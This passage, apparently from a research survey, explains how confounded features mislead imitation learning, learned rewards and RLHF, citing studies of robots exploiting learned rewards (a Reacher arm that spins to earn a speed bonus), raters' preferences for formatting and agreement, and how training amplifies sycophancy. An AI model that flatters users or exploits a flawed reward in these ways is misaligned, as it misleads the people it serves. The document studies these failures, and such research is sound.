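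In one study, 14 non-experts played a version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Each person practised for three minutes and then played for ten. The game had 306 features, each describing the contents of one square relative to the frog. A program looked for a small set of features that predicted the players' moves. It then practised the game using only those features, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for dying.

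One version of the program removed features one at a time, as long as its predictions hardly got worse. Another selected features separately for each player and kept those it had selected for at least half of the players. Both kept 9 to 12 features, including the squares on either side of the frog and the three nearest squares in the row ahead.

| Method | All 14 players | Best player only |
|---|---|---|
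| Copying the players' moves using all features | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Practising with the features inferred from play | 97.0 to 97.4% | 88.3% |

The percentages show how often the frog reached the goal. The players themselves succeeded in 31 to 55 per cent of their games. The comparison in the table favours the inferred features because the program that used them could also practise with rewards, while the copying program could not. But practice alone was not enough, since a program that practised with all 306 features still succeeded in under 0.2 per cent of games after almost 1.7 million steps.

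Given only the best player's games, the program missed one of the five squares that Cobo and colleagues considered essential, which they think explains its lower success rate. An irrelevant feature would probably have done less harm, because the program can learn to ignore one with practice but cannot recover a feature it no longer receives.

The program kept features that predicted what people did, whether or not those features caused it, so it would easily have kept a brake light as a predictor of braking. Frogger was a favourable case because the features described only the squares around the frog and didn't record the player's last move. On a task with such a record, the same procedure might well keep it and drop a useful feature that seemed redundant as a result.

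### Accurate preferences, bad rewards

With preference labels, the learner receives only judgments of whole performances. Tien and colleagues tested whether many accurate judgments are enough to teach a simulated robot the right goal. Besides the feeding task, they used Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and a task in which a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

All the feedback came from the true reward, a formula that scored each performance, rather than from people. The researchers first used this formula to train a competent robot. They then made the robot act at random to different degrees, from never to always, which produced 324 performances of varying quality. The formula labeled the better performance in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels, and a new robot learned to earn as much of that reward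 as possible.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards nearly always identified the better of two performances, yet the robots trained on them mostly failed. Poor training of the robots does not explain this, because the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the competent one in all three tasks. In Reacher, for example, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the competent one 3.4.

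In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. Performances with good scores in the training data tended very slightly towards faster movement, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered in the recorded performances, but a spinning arm reaches speeds that they seldom contained. At those speeds, the bonus can outweigh the rest of the reward even though its weight is small. The itch-scratching robot turned the end of its arm in circles because the reward favoured the movement of two of its joints.

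New pairs from the same source could not reveal these errors because none of them showed an arm spinning at full speed. Optimizing a learned reward pushes a system toward cases where the relevant and irrelevant features no longer occur together, as when a chatbot pads its answers.

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes the problem worse, first by removing distractors, their term for features that play no part in the true reward. For Reacher, these included joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the robot's performance, and the more the researchers left in, the worse the robot did. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the reward that sent the spoon past the mouth relied on a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A trainer who correctly marked that feature as relevant would not have prevented the error.

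Other experiments made the labels less reliable by using simulated raters that sometimes chose the worse of two similar performances, paid more attention to the end than to the beginning, skipped pairs in which both performances were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The learned rewards remained accurate on new pairs, but the robots' performance fell sharply. The rater that sometimes misjudged close pairs got fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong. One possible reason so few errors could matter, based on the calculation with answer length, is that when only a handful of pairs distinguish two features, a few wrong labels among them can change the weights.

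Skipping comparisons between two failures led to bad results, even though it introduced no wrong labels. A developer might let real raters skip these comparisons too, to spare them choices that seem pointless.

Missing features also caused failures. In one version of the feeding task, the labels depended on whether the food reached the patient's mouth, but the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. With that information, the success rate was 97 per cent. This is far above the 60 per cent in the main experiment, so the result also depends heavily on other details of the training. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn what the labels were based on, but not to do the task.

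In the itch-scratching task, the robot could not learn to scratch even with perfect labels, all the relevant measurements and no distractors. A scratch combines contact, movement away from the previous point of contact and limited force. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. This supports asking people for features, since a person can easily name "it scratched" as a feature, while a network has difficulty constructing it from positions and forces.

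These experiments show that accurate feedback can produce a bad reward, but they don't measure how often human trainers cause the problem. People did not choose the features, perform the tasks or compare the results. Human raters might notice that an arm is spinning absurdly, or they might add preferences that no formula contains, such as their taste for long answers.

### The same data, different goals

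Later researchers call this problem reward confusion. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six small tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. "Offline" means the performances compared come from a fixed collection recorded beforehand.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so its success fits "reach the goal" and "keep the water still" equally well, although standing still anywhere would satisfy the second. In two other tasks, the goal is usually in the same place, and in the sixth, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow. In these last three tasks, the misleading pattern held 90 per cent of the time in training and disappeared in the test.

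Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random starting points. A method's average score depended mostly on how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged 8.7 points with a standard deviation of 12.8, so the average describes few of the individual runs. The researchers' own method learned the spurious goal less often. It selects the performance whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then collects comparisons until that performance is placed in a complete ranking. Its average score was higher than the standard method's in all six tasks, though the statistical evidence was weak. A method that chose informative pairs without building a ranking scored below the standard method in four of the six tasks.

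If two training runs on the same kind of data learn different goals, the labels were consistent with both goals, and details of the training determined which one each run learned. A developer who trains one reward model and finds that it works has therefore not shown that the feedback was free of confounding, because another run on the same feedback might learn the wrong feature.

### Would more data or larger models help?

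More data helped in only some of the experiments by Tien and colleagues. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6 to 60 per cent in the feeding task and from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher, but stayed at about 1 per cent or less in itch scratching. In another task, which used a simulated running robot, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 pairs or more. The true reward in that task depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

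Recent work on robots suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models that use camera images and written instructions to control robots across many tasks. Three of these models were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. In a simulated test, the researchers told each model to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three kept trying to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another part.

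Every demonstration in a dataset could be faultless and still help teach a model the wrong feature. If one laboratory always films from the left and records one set of tasks, while another films from the right and records different tasks, a model trained on both sets can use the camera angle to select the task, with little need for the instruction. In a test with a real robot, Xing and colleagues trained a model on one instruction from viewpoint A and a different instruction from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

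They also express the strength of such a link mathematically. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the position of an object, and v an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. Suppose that two equally large sets of recordings have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each set. The link between u and v in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

link = 4 / (C + 4)

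where C adds up the variety of u and v in both sets, measured as entropy in bits. If each set has a single viewpoint and a single position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the position completely. If each set has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, each contributes 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to a third. The number of recordings does not appear in the formula. A laboratory that films a thousand more episodes from the same angle leaves the link as strong as before.

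Xing and colleagues show that overlap between the datasets can also weaken the link, for example if both laboratories use some of the same viewpoints. They found little visual overlap between the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, and far less variety within each than in ordinary image collections. Pooling data from many sources therefore does not guarantee variety within each source or overlap between them, although the pooled collection may look very diverse.

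*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for preference labels. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always has the same colour. When the task was to pick up a cube, a reward model given measurements of the scene judged 98 per cent of new pairs correctly, but 54 per cent after the researchers swapped the colours. The accuracy of a model given camera images instead fell from 83 to 17 per cent, far below chance, so that model must mostly have been relying on colour.

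Training on four tasks together helped, because the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two. On images with swapped colours, accuracy for picking up a cube rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The improvement was incomplete, perhaps because the model also received the task's name. It could still learn "red for picking up, blue for pushing", which fits every training example. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 only marginally improved models that learned from choices alone. As in the work by Tien and colleagues, a program generated the preferences.

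There is less evidence about larger models. Tien and colleagues tried larger networks and found a steady benefit only in the feeding task with the most data. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward more closely on performances like those it had trained on, but less closely on the behaviour the robot then learned. The result may not hold for language models, which are far larger than any of these networks.

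Current language reward models are much larger, but Lamparth and colleagues report that even the best of them respond to several irrelevant features, including the position of an answer and the confidence of its tone. Size has therefore not removed the problem, though the cause could be confounded feedback, raters' own biases, or both. A fair test would be to train small and large language models on the same confounded labels and compare them on pairs where the features conflict. Large models might do better because their earlier training on text may have already taught them to distinguish correct answers from long ones.

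## Which irrelevant features sway people who rate language models?

A reward model trained on confounded feedback can learn to favour features that raters ignore, so researchers have to analyse the labels themselves, rather than the model, to find out what sways raters.

### Testing one suspicion at a time

In the older method, researchers first guess which feature sways raters. If they suspect that raters like polite answers, they measure how polite each answer is and use regression to estimate how much politeness raises the odds of winning. The calculation is the same as for estimating one judge's weights, but the labels usually come from many people.

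Researchers suspected early on that raters favour longer answers and answers that agree with the user. Singhal and colleagues examined length in 2023, and later researchers treat the preference for longer answers as so well known that they adjust for it before looking for anything else. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The finding supported a simple explanation for it, that raters enjoy agreement and models therefore learn to agree from their ratings.

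A regression on hand-picked features misses any feature the researchers didn't think to measure. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead use a language model to read pairs of answers and propose principles that could explain the raters' choices. Their program then groups similar principles and checks which ones fit those choices.

### Discovering features from the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between the answers before using the labels. They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list that represents how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it.

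They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. This small neural network learns to summarise each difference with a few active features and reconstruct the original list from them. It has 32 features, four of which are active for a typical pair. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent one trait that often differs between the answers, such as the use of emojis. Its value is positive if the first answer has more of that trait, negative if the second does, and zero if neither stands out.

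Next, a language model describes each feature by comparing the answers in five pairs where the feature is strong. A second language model picks the answer that better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass. The correlation averages only 0.33, so a description is often a rough guide to what the feature measures.

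Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, a regression estimates

P(rater chooses A) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers that the regression fits to the labels. The weight β shows how well the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival does, compared with when it has less. A change of +20 points therefore means winning about 60 pairs in 100 instead of 40.

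Each regression includes only length and one other feature, so that feature's estimated effect also includes the effects of whatever else tends to occur with it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the raters' choices, but add that a model can learn a feature either way.

To see how much the features miss, they also trained a reward model on the full text of the answers. The features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, and the reward model scored 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap varied widely between datasets. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two models, the features captured 93 per cent of the reward model's advantage over guessing. On HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic published, they captured 30 per cent, so the list misses much of what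 sways those crowdworkers.

As another check, a language model compared 5,000 explanations that some raters had written for their choices with the features active in each pair. Sixty per cent of the explanations mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random. The comparison ignored whether the rater liked the feature, so praise for a list and a complaint about one both counted as mentioning lists.

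Across five datasets, 43 of the method's 50 leading features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for the earlier method of Findeis et al. The earlier method also missed the preference for headings and lists on Chatbot Arena, but it tended to find broader principles. Each method found some features that the other did not.

### What raters preferred in five datasets

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and embeddings probably do not capture it. Their results therefore cover advice, opinion and conversation, and do not show how often raters choose a wrong answer over a correct one because of its formatting or tone.

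| Dataset | Who chose | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| | | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| | | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| | | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
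| PRISM | Annotators encouraged to discuss contentious subjects | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| | | Won't give an opinion on a controversy | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| | | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Users voting on other people's comments | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
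| | | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters in all these datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Whether formatting is irrelevant depends on the request, as with length. One rater explained that a list made the stages of a bicycle tour easier to follow, which is a good reason to prefer a list there but not to prefer headings on a two-sentence reply.

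Most other preferences differed between datasets, and some reversed. To compare them, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same features. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone clearly helped on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature compared. A developer who mixes several datasets may therefore train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

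Raters within a dataset also disagree. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A single reward model would treat those people's choices as mistakes.

Researchers also cannot tell from the labels whether raters care about a feature if no pair of answers differs in it. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed more in content.

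### Why sustainability loses

Raters tended to reject answers that promote environmentalism, which is the largest effect in the table. The examples suggest that they did so because these answers strayed from the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one answer began by arguing that sustainability should guide fashion choices. Another user wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Raters preferred the answers that dealt with the question. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely cause, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

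This feedback is confounded because the raters correctly rejected answers that strayed from the question, but those answers often mentioned sustainability. A reward model could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, and might then score a good answer badly when somebody asks how to reduce emissions. The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Raters may have objected to evasive answers, but a model can satisfy them by sounding certain when it should not.

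Refusals on Chatbot Arena are different, because voters do seem to object to the refusal itself. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a toxic request while the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. That answer was better for the voter, so the preference is an error only by the standard of a developer who wants a model to refuse such requests. A reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9 per cent on the safety questions of a standard test, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

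### Do raters reward flattery?

Agreement is harder to study than formatting because agreeing with the user is often correct. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, an answer that agrees is accurate, and a rater who prefers it is not rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

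Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or impossible to verify, among other categories. It also rated every answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the other answer and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

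| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

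The figures are percentage points. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs, less in 24.9 per cent and equally in 39.6 per cent. In Community Alignment, the two answers agreed equally in 70 per cent of pairs.

The HH-RLHF data best fit the idea that raters like agreement where it is appropriate, since the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid ones. The Chatbot Arena data contradict this idea. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the largest figure in the table. That figure may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons. But with 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the standard error would be about 7 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the result.

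The preference for agreement was also stronger when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. On Chatbot Arena, when users were wrong but open to correction, voters slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. Voters there judge answers to their own messages, so users who don't want to be corrected decide whether a correction wins.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In most pairs, either both answers did this or neither did. When only one did, their figures imply that raters chose the answer that didn't challenge the claim 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Raters who strongly preferred flattery would have chosen it far more often.

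The language model that graded the answers is a weak point. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items, but two other language models agreed with it only 54 and 61 per cent of the time about which of two answers was more validating. Random grading errors pull such differences towards zero, so the real preference may be stronger than the table shows. With all three graders, the overall figure was positive in every dataset, though small in Community Alignment.

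These results weaken the claim that raters teach flattery because they generally like it. They don't refute the finding by Sharma and colleagues, who held truthfulness and other qualities constant, whereas this study compared the answers as they were. The labels could still do harm. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly favour agreement, but the feedback will again be confounded, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement with invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because they trained no model on the labels.

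They did find other possible sources of sycophancy. In one experiment, a language model replaced the human raters and scored answers by written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Under the supportiveness criteria, answers scored higher for validating the user's views and lower for challenging them. This resembles a naming error, since an answer can be supportive without agreeing. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Models trained on criteria emphasising one of these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on criteria emphasising its opposite. Values picked at random had mixed effects.

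Placing a description of the user directly before the question had a larger effect and required no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. A chatbot's sycophantic answer is therefore not by itself evidence of biased raters.

### How training can amplify a small bias

A preference of 58 to 42 may sound too weak to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference into frequent behaviour. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without departing too far from the original model. The ideal solution changes the probability of each answer y to a prompt x as follows:

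new probability = old probability × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the learned reward, β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov( A, e^(β r) ) / Z

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, across the answers that the original model would give to this prompt. Training therefore makes false agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers tend to have the larger values of e^(β r). If training pushes only gently, it is enough to compare averages: agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward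 gap.

Suppose raters prefer any answer that agrees with a false belief to any answer that corrects it 58 per cent of the time, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of 58/42, or about 0.32. If the original model endorses the false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, the formula gives 26 per cent after training with β = 1, 56 per cent with β = 5 and 86 per cent with β = 10. The share can rise this much while the raters' preference stays at 58 per cent because training rewards the same small advantage repeatedly.

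Real answers differ in many other ways, so the effect of a small gap would be less predictable. The effect also depends on the original model, because training has little to amplify if the model has learned the truth and almost never endorses the belief. A model that endorses it in only 1 per cent of its answers would reach about 5 per cent with β = 5.

The direction of the effect depends on which pairs of answers raters compare. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create the reward gap. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

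A simple count of wins can point the opposite way from the average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60 per cent chance of beating a correction, but the tenth is so fawning that its chance is only 1 per cent. Agreeing answers still win 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so gentle training would reduce agreement. The win rates calculated from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures are therefore not enough to tell whether training on those labels would make a model more sycophantic.

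### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier one. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models then scored all 128.

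On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake got a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training on these scores would often steer a model towards a user's mistake, even though the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

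To test the prediction about training, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, false agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. This result partly follows from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it also shows that a gap measured on scripted answers can predict which unscripted answers the reward model will pick.

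None of this measures bias in human labels. The mathematics assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences. A small reward model may be unable to tell whether muscle turns into fat and instead score the answers by how assured or encouraging they sound. The instructions may have made that more likely, because an answer written to support the user probably differs in style from one written to correct him. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or warmth. A positive gap could therefore come from biased raters, confounded feedback, the reward model's lack of knowledge, or a preference for an encouraging style.

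Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so the researchers predict that such labels produce more sycophantic models. The three human datasets give this prediction little support so far. Annotators for Community Alignment started their own conversations, yet they showed almost no preference for agreement. This is a weak test, though, because most of their choices were between answers that agreed with them equally.

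### Can a bad day change the labels?

All these analyses treat a rater's preferences as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that preferences shift with the rater's condition, such as stress after hours of distressing material. An irrelevant feature such as a soothing tone might then have little effect in the morning but decide the choice at the end of a hard shift.

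In their model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns from the average over all states. Suppose rested raters choose a blunt, correct answer over a soothing, vague one 70 per cent of the time, and strained raters do so 40 per cent of the time. If a third of the labels come from strained raters, the average is 60 per cent. If two thirds do, it is 50 per cent, and the reward model learns no preference between the two answers. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 50 per cent estimate more precise.

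Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with lasting conditions that push many raters in the same direction, such as a workload that a whole team shares, because random good and bad days would largely cancel out in a big dataset. As with illusory correlations, agreement among raters would not rule out the effect of such conditions.

The idea is plausible but untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. They concede that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers, although the same workers may do both jobs. Public datasets often include timestamps but seldom record workload or breaks, and they do not always identify the rater.

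Their plan is to look for traces in the behaviour of finished models, such as early and intense emotional validation. These would be hard to interpret because written criteria that reward supportiveness could produce the same style. A more direct test would be to show the same raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift and compare their choices.

### Do the labels express preferences at all?

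Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have a preference that an irrelevant feature could sway. They draw on public opinion research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. A rater who has to choose between two replies to a routine greeting may likewise have no preference.

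Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these empty answers from preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone with no settled view on how a chatbot should discuss abortion will judge by whatever comes to mind, which can depend on the wording or on which answer they see first. Other labels mislead because raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their disagreement is weak evidence about their values.

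As evidence, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency also skewed ratings in one direction, so it would not average out. But the reversals concern judgements of harm, and choosing the better of two answers may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly good and the other clearly bad.

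Inconsistent choices can also carry information. If a rater picks answer A in 75 per cent of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model treats this as a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but object that the model treats raters who have no preference, or who are responding to the order of the answers, in the same way, because they may produce a similar mixture of choices.

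At least some preferences persist across a person's conversations. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each person's conversations to estimate that person's taste for paragraphs or lists, and these estimates predicted the person's other choices slightly better than a single estimate for everyone did. But formatting is a simple matter of taste, and the result doesn't show whether people's views on harm or political neutrality are equally stable.

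A rater can be consistent and still judge answers by the wrong feature. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test, even if the developer meant something else. So will a rater who always chooses the longer answer. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore increase the influence of a spurious feature, if the remaining raters are the ones it sways most reliably.

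## Can people spot a wrong feature when shown what a model relies on?

A consistency test cannot catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, but a model trained on that rater's labels may be easier to check. If a program shows which words or which part of a picture led to a prediction, a person may see that this evidence is irrelevant to the task.

In explanatory interactive learning, a person sees what a model relied on and corrects that explanation as well as the answer. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with two steps. In a debugging session, the program selects examples, such as X-ray scans, and shows its prediction for each one and the region that most influenced that prediction. The person marks any region the model should not use, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner. In the update step, the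 program retrains the model with these marks, and the next session starts from the new model's explanations.

Correcting labels could not achieve the same result, because if the stamp usually appears with the disease, the model's diagnoses may already be right, with no errors to correct.

### Penalising the marked inputs

To make use of the marks, a program needs a measure of how much the model relies on each input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient, which is how much the output would change if one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. The person's marks form a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

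L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answers. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. The second term penalizes reliance on marked inputs. It multiplies the gradient for each input x_nd by the mark, so unmarked inputs drop out, and squares the result. The third term is the usual small penalty on large weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

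For example, a classifier might tell cows from camels by two inputs, the animal's shape and the ground. Each input is +1 if it suggests a cow (a cow's shape, or grass) and −1 if it suggests a camel (a camel's shape, or sand). In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier adds up the weighted inputs and uses the sigmoid function to convert the sum into a probability that the animal is a cow. With a weight of 1.1 on each input, that probability is 90 per cent for a cow on grass. As with length and correctness, any two weights with the same sum fit the training photographs equally well, and the penalty on large weights slightly favours an even split.

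With two classes, the gradient in the second term is (1 − 2p) times the input's weight, where p is the probability of "cow". If the person marks the ground as irrelevant, splitting the weight evenly adds a penalty of (0.8 × 1.1)², or about 0.77, times λ₁ for each photograph. Putting all the weight on the animal's shape avoids this penalty and fits the photographs just as well, so training now favours the right feature.

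Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They added a grey square to a corner of each picture. In the training data, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test data it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 96 per cent on tests with the original digits. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did as well as if the squares had never been added. However, every mark was correct because the researchers had placed the squares themselves.

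### What happens if the mark is wrong

Suppose the person marks the cow's shape by mistake. The same mechanism then moves all the weight to the ground.

| Input marked as irrelevant | Weight of shape | Weight of ground | Probability of "cow" for a cow on grass | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| Ground (correct) | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
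| Shape (wrong) | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

The wrong mark does more harm than no mark, and no one could detect this from the training photographs, because the model fits them equally well in every row. If some of the photographs showed cows on sand, the first term of the loss would counteract the wrong mark. Ross and colleagues expected people's marks to be imprecise, so they penalised the marked inputs instead of deleting them.

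A few marks can be enough to change what a model learns. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues made tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the colours of the corners and one about three pixels in the top row. Without marks, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 5 per cent of the pictures made them learn the other rule. When every batch of training data included marked pictures, 50 of them (0.2 per cent) were enough. Both rules were correct, so these marks did no harm, but 50 careless marks could presumably steer a model towards a spurious rule just as easily.

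The damage also depends on which features the model can still use after the marks. When Ross and colleagues penalised all pixels except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. When they penalised the corners, accuracy fell unless the network had plenty of training data, possibly because the top-row rule is harder to learn. So a person who wrongly marks the easiest relevant feature may leave the model with one it has too little data to learn.

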